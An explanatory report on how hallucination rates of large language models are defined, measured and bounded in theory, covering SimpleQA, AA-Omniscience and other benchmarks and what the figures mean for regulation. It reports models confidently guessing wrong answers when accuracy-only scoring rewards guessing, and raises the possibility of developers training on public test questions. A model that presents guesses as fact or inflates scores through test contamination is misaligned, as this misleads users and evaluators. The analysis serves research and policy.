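# Hallucination Rates of Large Language Models Since 2023 and Their Weight in Setting Regulatory Priorities

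## What counts as a hallucination and how its rate is calculated

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next from the words so far. Models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a dose that no guideline recommends. These statements are usually called hallucinations. Developers and outside researchers have published many estimates of how often they occur, which matter to governments deciding which faults of AI to tackle first.

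OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's tests of a new model, puts the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking below 1% in five subject areas. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put the rate of GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, at 81%. These figures can both be right because they have different denominators and come from different tests. OpenAI used everyday prompts and let the model search the web, while Jackson and colleagues asked hard questions that the model had to answer from memory.

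### Why a fluent answer can be false

In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. To answer a question, the finished model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this process checks facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. It only provides examples of fluent language, and a sentence can be grammatical even if it contains the wrong date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Later stages of training and web search can reduce such errors, but the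 model still writes its answer one word at a time.

### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and their neighbors

A factual error is a statement that conflicts with facts about the world, such as naming the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize, regardless of what text the model was given. A faithfulness error is a statement that the document supplied to the model does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical news article reporting that a company missed analysts' expectations and a summary saying that it exceeded them. Either kind of error can easily occur without the other. If the article misstates the company's revenue, a summary that repeats the figure makes a factual error but is faithful to the article, while a summary that corrects the figure without saying so makes only a faithfulness error.

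Researchers in machine translation first used the word "hallucination" for output unrelated to the source sentence, and researchers in summarization extended it to any passage that the source did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, the word came to cover factual mistakes too, but researchers in different fields still use it differently. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want the designers of every test to state what they check claims against (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence when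 two of them conflict.

Reasoning errors and outdated information also produce false statements, but neither involves inventing a fact. A model that adds one and one and gets three has made a reasoning error. A model whose training text ends in 2024 may name an official who has since left office, repeating a statement that was true when it was written. Giving the model current documents can correct outdated answers but not arithmetic errors. A test that only compares answers with a key cannot distinguish an outdated answer from an invented one, so test designers try to avoid questions that a model would get wrong only because its training text is old. In AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions could not have been answered before 2025.

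Benchmarks that define hallucination similarly can still measure different things. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. Under this definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes its definition as aligned with that of *HalluLens*, and also asks whether a statement is supported by what the model learned or the documents it was given. Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned from a source that disagrees with Wikipedia. They make the model cite a source for each claim,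 then check whether the source exists and supports the claim. A true statement with a bad citation therefore fails *HalluHard*, though it can pass *HalluLens*.

Definitions also differ on whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination when the model expresses doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so. Kim and colleagues class "I am not sure but maybe", followed by a wrong guess, as uncertainty. The AA-Omniscience grading scheme would count the same reply as incorrect, because its category for questions not attempted covers only replies that contain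 no answer. Kim and colleagues also show that a wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the knowledge, since it answers some questions correctly once they are reworded. About ten rewordings are enough to separate these cases fairly reliably from the rest.

For regulation, a broad definition of hallucination makes more sense than a narrow one. *HAD* (2025), a paper on software that detects hallucinations, defines them broadly as output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context. A false statement about a drug can harm a patient who acts on it, whether or not it also appeared in the training data. The broad definition still excludes honest admissions of ignorance, since the model isn't presenting a claim as fact.

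### Rates for short questions

The simplest tests use short questions with one right answer. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search or documents. A person or another language model then checks whether each answer is right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a well-known test of this kind, in which each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer.

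Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and it abstains on 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ all questions | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Wrong-answer share | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | wrong answers ÷ (right + wrong answers) | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

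The figures of 10%, 14% and 25% describe the same ten wrong answers, and each measure has been published as the "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the term for the wrong-answer share in its GPT-5 system card. Bang and colleagues use it for the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not refuse. Jackson and colleagues use it for the conditional rate, and Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, kept that definition when it released version 1.1 in October 2026.

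Jackson and colleagues calculate the rate as *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. A partially correct answer is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the key has 24.8. It adds to the denominator but doesn't count as a hallucination. They also tell the model beforehand to answer only if it is confident, so a high rate means the model guessed despite the instruction.

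The conditional rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, not how often a user will meet a false answer. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a conditional rate of 100%, while a model that abstains on every question has a rate of 0%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model in the table learned 20 of the facts on which it used to abstain, it would have 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its share of wrong answers would stay at 10%, but its conditional rate would double from 25% to 50%.

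Jackson and colleagues therefore rank models by the Omniscience Index, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. The model in the table scores 50. They acknowledge the oddity that a model that answered no questions would score 0, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth among 36 models.

A comparison that OpenAI published in 2025 shows how much the result can depend on the choice of measure. On SimpleQA, the older model o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but the newer model's share of wrong answers is about two thirds lower. Among attempted questions, the drop is smaller, from 76% to 54%. The conditional rate, which is the share of wrong answers among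 questions the model didn't get right, falls from 99% to 33%. Users of the newer model would see far fewer false answers, but only because it abstained more often.

Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize articles, calculates a model's hallucination rate using only the articles that the model summarizes. A model could improve its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

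### Rates for long answers

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain an error, so graders usually break it into separate statements. The claim-level rate is the share of statements that are false or unsupported. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such statement.

If 1% of claims are false, each answer contains 20 claims, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in an answer are true is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. About 18% of answers would therefore contain a falsehood. Errors are probably not independent, since one mistake often leads to another; Fan and colleagues found that early errors carry over into later turns of a conversation. With the same 1% error rate, the share of answers containing a falsehood could range from 1%, if errors are concentrated in as few answers as possible, to 20%, if no answer contains more than one.

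The response-level rate depends on the number of claims per response as well as the claim-level rate. If the claim-level rate falls from 1% to 0.77% while answers grow from 20 claims to 26, the response-level rate stays at 18%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar effect in a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of the previous model, GPT-5.4, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

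Counting rules also vary between publications. Fan and colleagues divide by the number of claims that their software could extract and verify, and they include only claims that come with a reference. For computer code they judge the response as a whole, so an average across their subject areas combines claim-level and response-level rates. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI counted minor and major errors in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes any error in its response-level rate, so the response-level figures in the two documents measure different quantities and do not form a single trend line.

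The grader also makes mistakes, and these make up a larger share of the reported errors as models improve. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and a grader catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the true ones, it flags about 30 claims in total, two thirds of them wrongly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flagged instances, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were verifier errors. The remaining 87 were deviations between sources or mismatches between versions, which the audit counted separately from hallucinations.

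### What government action can mean

Governments can act on hallucination through several legal forms, which depend on these rates to very different degrees. An advance rule is a duty that applies before any harm occurs. A legislature could require a developer to test a model before selling it for medical use, and bar the sale if the rate exceeded 15%. The model in the table would meet that limit if the law counted wrong answers among attempts, but break it if the law used the conditional rate. A disclosure duty is a lighter advance rule that requires the company to publish its error rates, or warn users that answers may be false, but lets it sell the product whatever the figures are.

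Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. A court would ask about one false statement and the person it injured, and an overall rate would matter mainly as evidence of whether the company had taken reasonable care. Where consumer law already forbids misleading claims in trade, an agency could act without a new statute against a seller who uses a claim-level rate to advertise answers as "99% accurate" when 18% of them contain something false.

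## Why language models make things up, and whether they must

A legal cap on error rates makes sense only if developers can meet it, so it matters whether better engineering could eliminate hallucination. Theorists have proved that certain kinds of models must make errors, but they have also described simple systems of other kinds that never do.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied how often a base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training, would produce falsehoods if every sentence in its training text were true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are different, since a model that has learned to add can get a new one right.

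The argument starts with an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains ten statements of fact. Fact A appears three times, B twice, C three times, and D and E once each. Facts that appear only once make up two of the ten statements, or 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be facts that the text does not contain. The estimate is rough for ten statements but good for a text with millions of them.

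A base model learns to imitate its source, and Kalai and Vempala assume that it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, the statements that a calibrated model produces with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in the source. If 20% of further statements from the source would be absent from the training data, a calibrated model must give roughly 20% or more of its probability to statements absent from that data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false. Since there are vastly more false statements about lunches than true ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

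In symbols, with a probability of at least 99%,

*H* ≥ *S* − *M* − 300 × *F*/*W* − 7/√*n*

Here *H* is the share of the model's statements that are hallucinations, *S* is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, and *M* measures miscalibration. *F* is the number of true facts, *W* the number of plausible falsehoods and *n* the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. If 200,000 of a million training documents each contain a fact that appears nowhere else, *S* is 0.2. With a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact and an *M* of 0.02, the minimum hallucination rate is 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%. If *M* is 0.25 instead, the right-hand side is negative and the formula sets no minimum.

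The bound differs greatly between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of its statements about lunches. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the bound does not explain why models invent references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, which a database could fix.

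Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Later stages of training can reduce hallucination but make the model less well calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before these stages and less so afterwards.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could escape the floor just by being badly calibrated. In the same mathematical setting, they proved that it almost certainly can't, unless it only repeats its training text. They define a model's innovation rate, *I*, as the probability that it produces a statement outside that text. If at most *K* statements are true and *U* statements are unseen, then with a probability of at least 1 − *d*,

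*H* ≥ *I* × (1 − *K*/(*dU*))

If one in a million unseen statements is true and *d* is 1%, the bracket is 0.9999, so almost everything new that the model produces is false. The formula does not include the size of the training text, so more data alone would not help a model that keeps producing new statements.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for lunches but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can produce a new statement that is correct. The experimental support is also thin. Das and Srivastava trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then judged by hand whether each of about 900 outputs could be a review, and asked four language models the same question. The share of failures closely tracked the innovation rate, but the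 test measured whether a text sounds like a review, not whether it is true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models, and that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if innovation continues.

### Why writing is harder than checking

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to question-answering models that can abstain. They proved that producing valid answers is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as telling valid answers from invalid ones.

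Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker, since it assigns a probability to every statement. We label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. This can go wrong in two ways:

- A false statement may have a probability above the threshold. The model will then also produce that falsehood at least that often when it writes.
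- A valid statement may fall below the threshold. A calibrated model gives about the right total probability to everything below the threshold, but the few valid statements there can absorb only a little of it. The rest goes to errors.

The model's error rate is at least 2*Q* − *V*/*E* − *m*, where *Q* is the share of the quiz that it gets wrong, *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and wrong responses, and *m* is its miscalibration at the threshold. The factor of two is there because valid statements make up only half the quiz. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model mislabels 10% of the quiz and *m* is 1%, it must answer at least 18.5% of such questions wrongly.

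For arbitrary facts, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This would hold even if the training text contained no errors and plenty of examples of "I don't know".

Other errors come from a poor model, and a better model can avoid them. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three. Models read text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it hard to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Such reasoning could not recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

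### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's most popular benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

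Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, we set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

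*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second penalty as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model with 80% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so a model that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0. Kalai and colleagues also found that the newer model became the more accurate of the two once the questions stated the scoring rule, which suggests that its lower accuracy came from abstaining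 rather than from knowing less.

They then tested whether the scoring rule affects how useful a safeguard appears. Four leading models from late 2025 answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, with check |
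|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it each time. Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

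I would not be surprised if accuracy tests slow progress on hallucination, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

This evidence compares scores, and nobody trained the same model under both scoring rules. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so the incentive to maximize accuracy is not decisive. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to everyday use.

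### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) sought a more general result in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, one that would cover every model a computer can run, whatever its design or training data. They imagined a world in which each question has exactly one correct answer, and defined hallucination as any failure to reproduce all of those answers.

Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century. It starts with any list of models that a computer program could write out, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A variation makes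 the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid but has little bearing on chatbots. It defines the correct answers to differ from the models' answers, so it shows that each model would fail in some possible world, but not that it fails on questions people ask in ours. Xu and colleagues also name some real tasks that current models fail, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, but the time this takes grows exponentially with *n* for ordinary software too.

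A model can be wrong infinitely often and still have a negligible error rate. There are infinitely many square numbers, but only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share keeps shrinking as the range grows. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses similar reasoning to reply to the impossibility proofs, and argues that the proofs cannot explain the problems models have in practice.

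### Abstaining and looking things up

The formal definition used by Xu and colleagues would count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has another correct answer. In their discussion, they drop this and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem for all computable models does not cover a model that can consult a search engine, database or calculator, because these tools give it information about the correct answers beyond its training examples.

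OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8 and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer too few questions for most people to want it as an assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies this trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. Search eases the trade-off by giving the model more information to answer from. But search does not help a model count the letters in a word, and when a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

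Another branch of theory treats the same trade-off as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings. At each step, an algorithm receives a new valid string and must produce another valid string it has not yet received. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that if the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm will make only finitely many errors, whichever language is the right one. However, that algorithm may produce only a vanishing share of the language.

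In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allowed errors to continue forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they constructed a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with that error rate but no lower one. They also found collections for which tolerating more errors does not let the algorithm cover more of the language. The collections that force a positive error rate are all too large to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Any collection of languages that computer programs can recognize is small enough to list, so the results on minimum error rates probably have little bearing on actual software.

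### What theory implies for the trend

The strongest reason to expect a lasting floor on hallucination rates is that some facts will always be rare. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the data grow, so more training text need not lower the floor for a base model. Other questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, have no answer that a model could find. Both problems limit how many questions a model can answer correctly, but a model that detects when it lacks an answer can abstain. Its share of wrong answers can then keep falling even if its accuracy stops rising.

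The theorems above don't predict a deployed product's hallucination rate. Developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders can't count the facts that appear in it only once, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their kind of calibration is impractical to compute for many models. The rate also depends on what people ask. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions about obscure facts wrong and 1% of all others. If 2% of its users' questions are about obscure facts, it gets about 1.4% of all questions wrong. If half are, it gets 10.5% wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. The theorems are compatible with that decline, but they would also be compatible with a plateau.

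The theory is most useful to lawmakers as a guide to drafting rules. A narrow system with stored answers could meet a rule that allowed no false answers, but a general chatbot might be able to comply only by refusing most questions. Any cap on errors therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how many questions the system answers. Otherwise, developers could meet the cap with a product that refuses too many questions to be useful.

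## Tests of short factual questions without search

Most chatbots can now search the web, but the knowledge a model gained in training still affects how well it searches. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Closed-book tests measure this kind of knowledge and whether a model declines to answer when it lacks it.

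### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. People wrote its questions by hand. Besides accuracy, its designers used an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy and its share of right answers among the questions it attempted. If a model attempts *m* of *n* questions and gets *c* right,

*F* = 2*c*/(*n* + *m*)

OpenAI's o4-mini has an F-score of 24%, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained more, has one of 30%. Unlike accuracy, the F-score therefore ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini higher.

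A model can still raise its F-score by guessing. An extra guess adds one to *m* but adds one to *c* only if it is right, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% would therefore gain, on average, by answering a question it had only a 20% chance of getting right.

In 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave more wrong answers than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. Around the same time, the New York Times published an article suggesting that hallucination rates rise as models get smarter. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quotes a rebuttal from Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2. Sanders did not deny that o3 would hallucinate more, but attributed this to the model making more attempts: "It's going to take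 more swings at the plate."

A model that attempts more questions can give both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 45 of them correctly, and abstains on the rest. Its successor has no additional knowledge but guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 right. Accuracy rises from 45% to 55%, while the share of wrong answers triples from 15% to 45%. Sanders offered no measurements, but o4-mini's results on SimpleQA fit the explanation, since it hardly ever abstained.

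If the rise in errors came from guessing, training could reverse it without teaching models any new facts. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's small models. Later in 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini almost matched o4-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA while giving far fewer wrong answers. The press claim was therefore fair for some models in early 2025, but it did not predict later results well.

By late 2025, the best of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested got 71% of SimpleQA right. As scores rise, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of the remaining "errors". By then, Google researchers had released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions selected from the original after checks for wrong answers and duplicates. Both sets are public, so a high score may partly reflect training on the questions.

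### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Unlike with SimpleQA, software wrote the questions, most of them are secret, and the main score deducts points for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these areas partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

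The software, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, drafted questions from textbooks, official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or deleted the bad ones. One draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many possible answers, so the software revised it to specify the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the documentation for the programming language Python was last modified, because that question tested knowledge of a particular page rather than of the subject.

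Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because a model that gets half of these questions wrong could still answer nearly all of its users' questions correctly.

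Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may also have favored OpenAI's models. GPT-5 itself still scored well below zero, though its accuracy was among the highest at launch. The questions are also limited to English, and many draw on American and British sources.

The instruction to abstain when unsure doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining. The Omniscience Index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model would maximize its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. A model that applied a stricter threshold, such as 80%, would be expected to score lower.

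Another language model grades the answers. For the launch, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5. Its instructions contain some debatable decisions:

- If the question asks for a software version and the key has "1.5.0", the answer "1.5" is incorrect, and so counts as a hallucination.
- If the key has "28" million dollars, the answer "28.1 million" is only partially correct, and so doesn't.
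- If a model professes ignorance but then names two people who might be the answer, the grader treats the question as not attempted, even if one of them is right.

Cases like these probably matter little when a model gets a third of the questions wrong, but they could matter a good deal when it gets 2% wrong.

### Results at launch

Only three of the 36 models in the November 2025 launch scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows four of the models. Its wrong-answer shares and two negative scores are calculated from the published accuracies and conditional rates.

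| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest conditional rate. Anthropic could truthfully have advertised it as the model least likely to guess when it lacked the answer. But it answered so few questions correctly that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Haiku and more than twice as many wrong ones.

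GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released a week before the launch, gave fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, GPT-5. It came second, with a score above zero. Since no model got more than 39% of the questions right, GPT-5.1 must have got fewer than 39% wrong, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. Both models faced the same questions, instruction and grader, so neither an easier test nor a more lenient grader can explain the drop of at least 10 percentage points.

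Newer and more capable models were not always more reliable, though. Larger models tended to know more, but they did not consistently have lower conditional rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had a conditional rate of 51% and scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, a much newer model with better results on general tests.

Rankings varied by subject too. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The overall winner was not the best model for health questions, so regulators who want to know about medical errors need results for medicine. The 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published are too few to provide them, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this public sample is reliable only for overall scores.

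### New graders and harder questions

Artificial Analysis has since changed the grader twice. In the first half of 2026, Google withdrew the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had graded the launch results, and Artificial Analysis replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On August 6, 2026, it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. A law that set a limit based on this benchmark would face the same problem, because the grader's owner can retire it at any time, and nobody could then repeat the original test exactly.

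Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of many tests, provides only weak evidence of how the August change affected AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the effect as small because most models moved by less than a point on the index. At the time, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index and the conditional rate 4%. If a model's accuracy had risen by five points and its conditional rate had fallen by five, the index would have risen by only 0.6 points. The company also changed the graders of two other tests on the same day, so the effects of the changes could have offset each other.

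With version 1.1 in October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions.

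Dropping easy questions affects some measures more than others. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, deleting 30 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 43% and its index from 50 to 29. Its conditional rate stays at 25%, because that measure ignores right answers. The new and corrected questions in version 1.1 could shift the conditional rate in either direction.

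The new version also comes with a public sample of its questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average score on the public questions was 0.2 points below the average on the private ones. Because this gap is so small, if later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, their developers have probably trained them on the public questions.

### Knowledge against caution

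Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (formerly called the Omniscience Index) of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. Its conditional rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

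Claude 4.1 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the 2025 launch, gave wrong answers to about 31% of questions. Fable 5.2's share is 12%, on a set that is harder for most models. The grader and settings have also changed, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is hard to see how those changes could account for most of it. Fable 5.2's conditional rate is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%, mainly because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left in the denominator.

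Extra thinking made little difference. Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly at its "high" setting and 79% at its maximum, and its share of wrong answers barely changed. This is expected in a memory test, since a model usually can't work out an obscure name or date by reasoning.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest conditional rate on the board, at 4%. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, has a similar rate, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. Small models generally know less, so LFM3-1.7B probably ranks this high because it abstains. A law that capped the conditional rate at 15% would allow LFM3-1.7B onto the market but exclude Fable 5.2.

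With an accuracy of about 49%, Carbon would give wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 51% of questions, or about 2% of all questions. The next table compares Carbon with Fable 5.2 on that basis, using different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 49 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Abstained or partially right | 9 | 49 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 67 | 47 |
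| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −29 | 31 |

Fable 5.2 gives 30 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also 10 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. This threshold depends heavily on Carbon's accuracy. It would be about 1.8 if Carbon got 60% right and about 4.1 if Carbon got 40% right.

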